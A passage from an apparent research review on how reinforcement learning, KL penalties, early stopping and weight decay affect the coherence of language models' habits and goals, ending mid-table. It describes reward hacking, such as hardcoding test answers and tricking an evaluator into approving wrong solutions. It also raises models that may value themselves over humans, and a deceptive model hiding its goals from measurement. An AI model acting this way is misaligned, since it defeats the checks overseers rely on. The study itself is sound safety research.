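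The starting model limits what either approach can achieve. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage, the probability a pretrained model gives to good answers, is necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found, on synthetic reasoning tasks, that later training improved reasoning only if pretraining had already established the basic skills. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning in general fails to add such skills afterwards unless it lasts about as long as pretraining. A shortfall caused by missing skills could therefore persist through any reinforcement learning run of ordinary length.

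### Rare solutions decide the dispute

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same experiment. They drew 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen and Google's Gemma-3-12B before and after 200 steps of training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after training.

| Model and training data | Benchmark | One attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | AIME 2024 | 16 → 33 | 90 → 83 |
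| Qwen, mathematics | AIME 2025 | 12 → 24 | 77 → 83 |
| Gemma, mathematics | AIME 2025 | 18 → 21 | 67 → 60 |
| Qwen, mathematics and coding | CodeContests (coding) | 20 → 32 | 63 → 60 |
| Qwen, mathematics | BoxNet (puzzles) | 4 → 10 | 34 → 51 |

The result depends on problems that the model solves very rarely. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the model solves one 20 percent of the time and the other once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the first rate to 60 percent and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 triples from 10 to 30 percent. But pass@1024 falls from 82 to 50 percent, because the model was already almost certain to solve the first problem within 1,024 attempts and now never solves the second. If training had instead raised the second rate to one in a hundred, pass@1024 would have reached nearly 100 percent. Coverage tends to grow where the starting model almost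 always fails, as on BoxNet, and Cheng and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with *ProRL*.

They caution that Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 could easily be due to chance, since it comes from two problems that the starting model had solved only three times and once in 1,024 attempts. The coding results include a stronger example of a drop. One question asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The starting model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training on mathematics and coding, every program the model wrote for this question was too slow and timed out. On another question, about switching on lamps, successes rose from 0 to 74.

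This reconciliation covers the benchmark, the training data and the starting model, but not the length of training. Cheng and colleagues measured coverage after 200 steps, a tenth as many as in *ProRL*.

### Variety falls as training continues

Training also makes the model's answers less varied. The usual measure is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many continuations and low when it favors a few. Khatri and colleagues saw entropy fall in every run, whatever the batch size, answer length or model size. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy falls faster on questions that resemble the training tasks. Models whose entropy fell more severely also had confidence that matched their accuracy less well. *PEAR* (2025) cites work by Cui and colleagues that attributes the fall in entropy to updates on answers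 that were already probable and scored better than average.

Less variety means less exploration, so the rate of accidental presses in Turner's button example may fall as a run gets longer. If the chance started at one in a million and halved every 100,000 attempts, even an endless run would have only about a 13 percent chance of containing a press. The entropy measurements concern answers to test questions and don't show how the chance of any particular rare action changes, but they make a steady rate look doubtful.

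Entropy doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's sampling until its entropy matched the starting model's, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the starting model at large *k*. Khatri and colleagues compared two training runs with different batch sizes. Entropy fell almost identically in both, but the run with larger batches scored much better on tests outside its training set.

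### Fewer methods for each question

A model's entropy can fall because it uses fewer methods or because it words the same method more uniformly. To distinguish these two causes, Cheng and colleagues counted what they call reasoning routes, the main strategies behind answers, such as simplifying an equation or searching through all the cases. Differences in notation and arithmetic errors don't change an answer's route. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after mathematics training, and used a language model to group the answers by route.

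The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one coding question, the starting model used three routes, while all 16 of the trained model's answers used one of them, based on binary search. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers followed a route that none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question used. On another coding question, the starting model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of 16 answers.

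The safer reading of the 12.7 percent is that training made some rare routes more likely and removed others, not that it created new methods. If the starting model uses a route 5 percent of the time, 16 answers will miss it 44 percent of the time, so a second batch from the starting model would probably also contain routes that weren't in the first.

The researchers counted routes within each question, so the count could fall from 3.24 to 2.66 even if the model's behaviour across questions stayed as inconsistent as before. Each test question also had only one outcome worth favouring, the correct answer. Højmark and colleagues could detect a change in o3 because their tests made it choose between the grader and the user. The experiments on compute and coverage offered no such choice, so coherence could have risen, fallen or stayed the same along any of their curves.

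### Habits that survive full convergence

Cheng and colleagues also ask what the mixture of methods would be if training never stopped. In their mathematical model, as in that of Chen, Li and Zou, the policy picks a method and then writes an answer, but in theirs training improves both steps, under a KL penalty. They work out where training converges for a given penalty strength β, then let β shrink towards zero.

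Suppose the starting model is asked for the Fibonacci function and writes a wrong formula 40 percent of the time, a recursion 30 percent of the time and a loop 20 percent of the time, and hardcodes the three expected answers 10 percent of the time. The last three methods can all pass the tests. In the limit, the wrong formula disappears and the other methods grow in proportion to their starting probabilities, to 50, 33 and 17 percent. The policy now passes every time, so its shortfall is zero, but it still uses recursion and loops in a ratio of three to two, as the starting model did. It also hardcodes the answers 17 percent of the time, up from 10 percent.

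This follows from the rule for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the probabilities of methods that earn the same reward by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. In Chen, Li and Zou's model, training converged on a single pattern because the success rates were fixed. Here the policy gets better at carrying out each method, so every method that can work approaches a perfect score and they all end up earning the same reward.

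Cheng and colleagues note that with no KL penalty, the policy collapses onto whichever working method was most common at the start. In the example, it would always write a recursion. For another question, a different method might have been most common, so even this policy could end up as a kludge of different methods.

Their theorem also covers questions outside the training set. The model treats a new question as a blend of the training questions that resemble it, and keeps only the methods with the most support among them. Suppose two training questions resemble the new one equally. A loop solves both, but a recursion solves only the first, so the converged policy will use only loops on the new question. If only a recursion works there, the policy's success rate drops from 30 percent to zero. Cheng and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to the sorting method on the coding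 question about pairs of numbers, but they didn't test this directly.

Under the theorem, training on many questions therefore creates some pressure towards uniform behaviour because it favours methods that work on most of them, although always writing a loop is still a heuristic.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The list of methods is fixed, so training can't invent one, and the features that the model uses to compare questions never change. Learning on one training question also doesn't affect how the model handles another. Real networks violate all of these assumptions, so the theorem can't be used to predict how much of its starting mixture a real model would keep. It still shows that a mixture of habits can persist without early stopping, because in the theorem's setting the mixture remains after training has converged and the shortfall has vanished.

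## Experiments with early stopping, penalties and weight decay

In the theorem by Cheng and colleagues, a mixture of habits remains after training even when nothing cuts the run short. Real runs usually limit optimization in some way, such as early stopping, a penalty or weight decay. The claim that under-optimization preserves incoherence assumes that these limits preserve the mixture, but a limit could also remove it while still keeping reward below its maximum.

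### Stopping before the true reward falls

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that training on a proxy reward will raise the true reward at first and may lower it later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically and derives a rule for when to stop training.

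A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Together, the possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never randomize. A reward function is a direction in the same space, the one in which expected reward rises fastest. The proxy and the true reward are two such directions, with an angle θ between them. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

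Suppose that training starts inside the shape and moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the shape, and training can only continue by sliding along it. The slide still raises the proxy, though more slowly, and it may lead away from the true reward. If the slide is at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward could be up to θ further away, so it might fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The rule is therefore to stop when

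$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{fastest possible rate of gain}$$

If the proxy is 30 degrees off, training stops when the proxy rises at less than half its fastest rate. At 60 degrees, the threshold is 87 percent of the fastest rate, so training stops much sooner.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids up to 14 squares wide, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. With the rule, it never fell, but on average 10 to 44 percent of the reward was lost, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is large because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within θ of the proxy would start to fall, even though most of the others would keep rising. The rule also needs a good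 estimate of θ, because if the real angle is larger than the estimate, the true reward may fall as far as it would have without the rule.

These experiments provide little evidence about heuristics. Karwowski and colleagues produced partly optimized policies by computing them with a planning algorithm and adding randomness. In one version, the policy's probability of taking an action depends on how much reward would follow if it acted optimally afterwards. Such a policy ranks its actions by a single reward function but chooses the best one less reliably than an optimal policy would. It is under-optimized but fairly coherent, and stopping later would only make it choose the best action more reliably.

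### Early stopping against a learned reward model

For language models, the classic experiment on early stopping is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights stand in for human judgement. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, and then trained language models to score well with the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell, closely following this curve:

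$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here *d* measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. By this formula, a policy loses the whole gain when it has moved about 2.7 times its distance at the peak. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run early. At the same distance, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, the penalty and early stopping both work by keeping the policy near its starting point.

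In most later experiments, the penalty also added little protection. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on a model with 8 billion parameters and found similar reward hacking at all of them. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), early stopping triggered by a reward-hacking detector did better than a KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

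How far a policy can safely move depends on how good the proxy is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL distance the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, moving further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so a thousand times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent. The formula fits their experiments closely, although they optimized by selecting and reweighting answers and didn't run reinforcement learning.

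The best time to stop training can also come very early. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), ordinary training raised the proxy reward close to 0.9 within about 50 steps, and by then the model was already exploiting it. Restricting updates to a single trusted direction delayed the exploitation beyond 400 steps but limited how much the model could learn.

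### What early stopping leaves in the model

Early stopping can keep a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward, but it doesn't fix the flaw. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to make an evaluator answer "yes" to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved at first. Much later in training, the model learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions, and accuracy collapsed while reward kept rising. Stopping at peak accuracy avoided the collapse, as did giving the evaluator the correct answers for just 1 percent of the prompts.

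Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, help explain why short runs are safer. They prove, for a simplified policy, that a mistaken reward for an answer hardly affects training if the starting model is unlikely enough to give that answer. The probability their bound permits shrinks as the run gets longer, by a factor of about 22,000 for each unit of training time if the numerical features describing each answer have length 1. This is a worst-case guarantee, so real policies may stay safe for longer.

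Longer training on a flawed reward can also make behaviour more uniform. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Patterns that earned higher reward spread to most responses, and even to the trained models' reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score. Stopping earlier would presumably have limited this spread.

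This supports the claim that early stopping preserves scattered habits, but only for habits of style. A verbal pattern that appears in every answer is still a heuristic. Baldo and colleagues used another language model to detect such patterns during training and penalize them. This corrected the reward, which reduced the need for early stopping and let training run longer with better results.

### Staying close to the start without a penalty

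Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. They trained dozens of models with each method and tested them on unrelated skills.

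At the same level of performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all of their old skills, while those trained on examples forgot a lot. Forgetting depended on the KL distance from the starting model, measured on the new task. This distance explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 percent in the language models. In the image experiment, measures of weight change explained at most 58 percent.

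To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods. Penalizing wrong answers made little difference, but training the model on its own answers mattered because this only reweights behaviour it already shows. When they trained the image network on example labels chosen to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

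They also prove that, under idealized conditions, policy gradient training with a pass/fail reward converges to the perfect policy nearest to the starting one. In the Fibonacci example with four methods, that policy is the same mixture of recursions, loops and hardcoded answers that Cheng and colleagues derive for a vanishing KL penalty. Its KL distance from the starting policy is 0.51, compared with 1.20 for always writing a recursion and 2.30 for always hardcoding.

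In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, however, a policy trained with no penalty collapses onto a single method. The two results differ because they idealize the update differently. Shenfeld and colleagues treat training as repeatedly keeping the successful answers and refitting the model to them, which preserves the proportions of the methods. Cheng and colleagues use plain policy gradient, under which common actions gain probability faster than rare ones, so the most common method comes to dominate. In both cases, the surviving behaviour depends on the starting model's habits, and training does not replace them with a single general method.

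Other comparisons support the finding on forgetting, with exceptions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Its analysis of a simplified case suggests that reinforcement learning can cause more forgetting if the starting policy has only one main way of answering. Cheng and colleagues prove in a theoretical model that supervised training keeps only the methods in its examples. But their supervised Qwen model beat their reinforcement-learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

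Shenfeld and colleagues compared models that performed equally well on the new task, so their result doesn't mean that a policy stays near its starting point however long it trains. Gao and colleagues saw KL distance grow roughly with the square of the number of steps when they trained without a penalty. The type of reward may explain the difference. With a pass/fail reward, updates stop once every answer passes, but a reward model can always give a slightly higher score. Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't test the largest models or training on answers from slightly outdated copies of the policy, which is common in large runs.

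Training a model far from its starting point can also erase behaviour that developers want. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on grade-school mathematics and found that their safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL distance from the starting model grew, though larger models lost less. Methods that keep a model near its starting point protect its safety training along with any unwanted behaviour it already has.

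### Which recipes still use the KL penalty

Developers still commonly use the penalty when they train against a learned reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it stops the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. Lambert observed that recipes for reasoning models often omit it. Khatri and colleagues left it out of their baseline to match published reports on the large-scale training of the Magistral and MiniMax models. *ProRL*, however, included a penalty when training a reasoning model.

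Some recipes keep a penalty but update the reference model during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning, which can make a model stop thinking too soon. Its KL penalty measures distance from a reference copy of the policy, which training regularly replaces with the current version. This limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move from the original model. So a KL penalty doesn't by itself show that a model stayed close to its starting behavior.

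*ARMOR* (2026) suggests why developers of long runs might avoid a fixed reference. Its experiments started from the best version of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, just before its scores began to fall. A penalty for moving away from that version couldn't keep training both stable and improving, and at its highest strength it discouraged useful and harmful changes alike. A penalty for moving away from the original model was worse and quickly damaged performance. This is a problem for anyone hoping to preserve a model's starting character through heavy training, because the penalty that does so most directly did the most damage.

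### Weight decay and grokking

Weight decay, by contrast, does not depend on the model's original behaviour. The best evidence about its effects comes from grokking. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described this phenomenon in small networks trained on simple algorithmic problems. A network could fit its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, then reach perfect accuracy on the new ones long afterwards.

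A typical problem is addition on a clock face with 23 hours, where 20 + 5 gives 2. There are 529 possible sums, and the network trains on perhaps 368 of them. It can memorize those answers, or it can learn the rule and also get the other 161 right. It usually memorizes first. Once the training answers are nearly perfect, the errors that drive learning almost disappear, but weight decay keeps shrinking every weight that isn't needed to maintain accuracy. A memorized table needs weights for each sum, whereas the rule covers all of them with the same weights, so decay gradually removes the table and the network comes to rely on the rule.

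Removing weight decay usually prevents grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that a small transformer trained without decay never grokked and apparently never formed the general algorithm. With decay, grokking took about 3,000 to 20,000 passes through the data, and was faster with stronger decay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that every network with a nonzero decay setting up to 0.003 learned the rule within 15,000 passes, while none without decay did. At 0.01, the networks couldn't even fit the training examples.

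*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps these outcomes across 7,560 runs of the 23-hour problem. Depending on the learning rate and the decay strength, networks memorized, grokked, learned the training answers and then forgot them, or never learned at all. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a formula to 297 runs that grokked. Under this formula, a tenfold reduction in decay makes grokking take about 4.4 times as long. The amount of training data had an even stronger effect, as expected if memorizing requires larger weights with each added example while the rule stays the same size.

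*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) produced grokking with penalties other than weight decay. In one case the standard measure of weight size rose while the network generalized, so a general solution need not have a small total weight. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without decay eventually generalized but later lost the ability, while a decay of 0.01 kept it stable. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) removed decay after a network had learned to handle nested brackets, and the network kept the algorithm. This last result suggests that decay helps a network find a general solution more than it helps keep one, but the collapse in the previous experiment suggests that this varies.

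In these experiments, weight decay replaced many separate answers with one general method. This is a reason not to list it with early stopping as something that keeps models incoherent. Decay does hold reward slightly below the maximum, but a network trained with it can still be more unified than one trained without it.

Weight decay can favour a method the developer doesn't want. The Fibonacci reward has only three tests, so a program that stores 0, 1 and 55 may be simpler than one that computes the sequence. With thousands of tests, computing the sequence would be simpler than storing the answers. If decay has the same effect on motivations, it would favour whatever compact rule covers the training tasks, which could be doing the intended task, seeking the grader's approval or following a small kludge.

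### Whether reinforcement learning runs are long enough

In a standard optimizer, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting, so we can estimate the total decay over a run. Khatri and colleagues used their optimizer's default decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0000005. The table compares their longest run with a grokking run from *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. It also includes the supervised stage before the reinforcement learning, assuming that stage used the same decay and a constant learning rate.

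| Training run | Learning rate | Decay | Steps | Shrinkage from decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23-hour addition, until grokking | 2.4 | 0.00012 | 8,300 | about 90% |
| Supervised stage, 8-billion-weight model | 0.00003 | 0.01 | about 16,000 | about 0.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, same model | 0.0000005 | 0.01 | 7,400 | about 0.004% |

At that rate, the reinforcement learning run would need more than 400 million steps to apply as much decay as the grokking run. The comparison is rough because the optimizers and networks are very different, but it would take a very large correction to close a gap of about 60,000 times.

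The runs also differ in how often they repeat their data. The grokking network saw every training example 8,300 times. If the longest reinforcement learning run used batches of 2,048 answers, with 16 answers per problem, it visited each of its roughly 52,000 problems about 18 times. Grokking in these small networks also began after they had mastered their training examples. The mathematics runs probably never reached that point, since their pass rate levelled off near 0.65 on similar problems.

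So weight decay is unlikely to have merged this model's habits into one general method during reinforcement learning. It was also too weak to erase unused circuits, which some arguments about scheming require it to do. If decay did either in a language model, it more likely did so during pretraining, which is a much larger stage. This evidence comes from a single published recipe, and other developers may use stronger decay or higher learning rates.

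### From behaviour to goals

None of these experiments measured a model's goals. Karwowski and colleagues and Gao and colleagues measured true reward, Shenfeld and colleagues measured skills and KL distance, and the grokking researchers measured accuracy on unseen problems. Early stopping, a KL penalty with a fixed reference and training on a model's own answers all kept behaviour close to where it started. It is a fairly direct inference that they also preserve the model's motivations, because a new goal can have had little effect on a policy that behaves almost as before. The model could still have a new goal that doesn't show in training situations.

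The inference from grokking is much weaker. A network that has learned to add hasn't acquired a preference about anything, and no result here shows that a general algorithm for a task resembles a general goal across tasks. A more direct test would train copies of one language model with different amounts of decay, for long enough that decay has an effect, and then apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to each copy. If the copies with more decay followed the grader's preferences more consistently across unrelated tasks, that would be evidence that decay can lead to general goals as well as general algorithms.

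## Measurements of coherence in trained models

To test whether a model pursues a general goal, researchers need a definition of coherence that they can score. They have tried resampling a model's mistakes, checking whether its stated preferences fit one ranking of outcomes, and comparing its actions with those of an agent that pursues a known goal. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model. Testing the claim that under-optimization preserves incoherence also requires measuring coherence at several points in one training run, which researchers do much less often than measuring a finished model.

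### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting like a "hot mess" with no stable goal at all. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same on every attempt, as when a model always picks answer C and the right answer is B. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

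$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

An incoherence score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means none of its mistakes are consistent. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by retraining a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and vary the random sampling of its answers and, on some benchmarks, the worked examples in the prompt.

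On coding tasks they run a set of unit tests after each attempt. If a test passes with probability *p*, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, and they average both over the tests. Suppose a task has ten tests, and a model improves on it during training as follows:

| Version | Never pass | Pass half the time | Always pass | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
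| Earlier | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Later | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |

The later version could be at least as good on every test, and its error has fallen from 0.40 to 0.10. But its error-incoherence has doubled, because it makes its remaining mistakes only some of the time.

With only one test, the score equals the pass rate, since $p(1-p)$ divided by $1-p$ is *p*. For the two-action policy, the score would rise from 1 percent to 99 percent during training, as the policy went from almost always failing to almost always passing. The score can therefore rise while a policy gets closer to the reward optimum. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can have a lower error and a higher error-incoherence, which they consider useful because it lets them compare the kinds of mistakes that weak and strong models make.

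### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included GPQA's science questions, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software. They also included questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

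Their most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning. When they sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, its mistakes were less consistent on the questions it reasoned about longer. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions. O3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly. On GPQA, the Qwen3 models had nearly the same levels and slopes whatever their size, although the larger ones were more accurate.

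Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's attempts at their median length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench.

On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. Their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate for all the questions, whereas variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Mistakes on the hardest questions also tended to become less consistent with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence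 better than model size did.

Raising the reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so their mistakes became more consistent. Averaging several answers had a clearer effect. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For a model with squared bias and variance of 0.05 each, averaging four answers would reduce error-incoherence from 50 to 20 percent. An agent usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

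None of these comparisons varies how long a model trained. The Qwen3 models differ in size, and the reasoning budget is a setting that users change after training.

### Networks trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on whether a network learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. They trained small transformers, with about 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a simple optimization program. The program minimized a bowl-shaped function of four variables, which curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, by taking downhill steps of fixed length from random starting points. The training data consisted of 20,000 of these walks, each 4,096 steps long, and the transformers were trained to predict the next step from the current position, written out as digits.

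Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from 4,096 starting points. Here bias is how far the networks' average end point lay from the bottom of the bowl, and variance is how much the end points spread. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps at every network size. The smallest networks plateaued early because they lost the path and got stuck. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased, so the larger networks' remaining error was mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps.

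This is relevant to under-optimization because a network can fall short of the minimum even when its average direction is right. But the networks learned by copying a program's steps, not from reward, and the researchers varied only network size. To find out whether a network learns the objective first, they would have needed to save copies of one network at different points in training and run each copy.

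### What the score leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's definition of incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, has little to do with what people mean by the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence above 99.9 percent, but it almost never makes a mistake. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to randomize, so a perfect rock-paper-scissors player would count as incoherent because its moves vary from game to game.

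The critic also disputed the emphasis on larger models. As the Gemma 3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. In the bowl experiment, small networks failed because they couldn't follow the path, so their bias isn't evidence about whether they were pursuing some other goal.

Hägele and colleagues also give a reason to expect models to be incoherent. They argue that very few dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time by a fixed rule) act as optimizers, so a model won't become one without considerable effort. The critic replies that very few dynamical systems write grammatical English either, but language models do because developers train them to. Developers also put a great deal of effort into making models finish long tasks.

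One commenter defended the work by arguing that a model that had become very capable while learning the wrong goal would fail consistently, like a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right when its designers wanted it to collect a coin. If bias shrinks faster than variance as models improve, this is some evidence that they learn the right target. The critic answered that a model hiding its goals would give friendly answers with inconsistent mistakes for as long as researchers were measuring it, so the measurement would look the same for a deceptive model as for a harmless one.

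Splitting the attempts at each question by length controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but it leaves one alternative explanation. A long chain of reasoning can make any answer to a question look plausible, while a short one may do so for only one or two. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model's goals.

The score also combines several kinds of failure. A coding agent might forget an instruction it read an hour earlier, fail to look up something it needed, or weigh two conflicting rules badly. Researchers could separate these by repeating the instruction just before the decision, or by letting the agent ask for information, and then counting the mistakes that remain. If repeating the instruction prevented most of the mistakes, the incoherence would be a problem of memory over long tasks and would be weak evidence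 about the agent's goals.

Replying to the criticism, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name and listed kinds of coherence that the experiments hadn't covered, such as whether the mistakes within a single transcript are related. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the result about long tasks their most robust finding and describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. The paper's abstract still suggests that future AIs are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This claim goes beyond the data, because the experiments compare each model with a known correct answer and can't detect an open-ended goal.

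Hägele and colleagues note that bias would matter more if the training reward were badly specified, though they didn't think their own tasks had this problem. A model could become very good at maximizing such a reward and still do the wrong thing every time, so bias relative to what the developers intended would dominate even as variance disappeared. The Fibonacci model that always hardcodes its answers is an extreme example, because it has reached the reward optimum and has no variance, but it fails on every untested input.

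### Preferences that fit one ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measure coherence in a sense closer to the usual one. They sample a language model's preferences independently and test whether a utility function can account for them.

If a model prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A, its preferences form a circle and no ranking fits them. A model that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a circle in about one in four sets of three outcomes. Ten outcomes contain 120 sets of three, so this model would produce about 30 circles, while a model with one stable ranking would produce none. Coherent preferences over many outcomes are therefore unlikely to arise by chance.

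Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of current models were highly coherent and that this coherence emerged with scale. They interpret this as a sign that models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Some of these values are worrying, and in some cases a model valued itself above humans.

This result and the one by Hägele and colleagues can both be true, because a model's typical choices may fit a ranking even though single answers vary a lot. In one of their examples, Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked the same question about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this question because its answers varied more than almost any other's, so it doesn't show how stable the model's preferences are in general, but it does show that one sampled answer can be a poor guide to what a model prefers. For open-ended versions of the safety questions,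 answers also varied more when the models reasoned for longer.

A model could state perfectly consistent preferences and still not act on them when given tools and a task. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by changing o3's beliefs about the grader and observing what it did on tasks.

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in pretraining as well as in size, so a trend with scale can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Pretraining alone might already make stated preferences coherent, as Anthropic's persona selection model would suggest. Comparing a model's preferences after pretraining, after short reinforcement learning and after long reinforcement learning would help settle this.

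### Policies that would be optimal for many rewards

Measures based on actions avoid the gap between stated preferences and behaviour, but they run into the problem of the lookup table, which maximizes some utility function like every other policy. Dylan Xu, with Richard Ngo as his mentor, proposed a way around it in 2024. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* starts from the fact that some policies are optimal for many reward functions and others for almost none. The measure compares two ways of generating a policy. One picks an action at random for every state. The other picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is optimal for it. The coherence of a policy is the ratio

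$$C(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward, then optimal policy})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random actions})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the policy gives no evidence either way.

In a simple example, the trash robot is in a building with two rooms, A and B. In each room it can stay or walk to the other, and each of the four moves has a random reward between −1 and 1. Distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. There are four policies, so choosing at random gives each one a quarter of the time.

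| Policy | Optimal for | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
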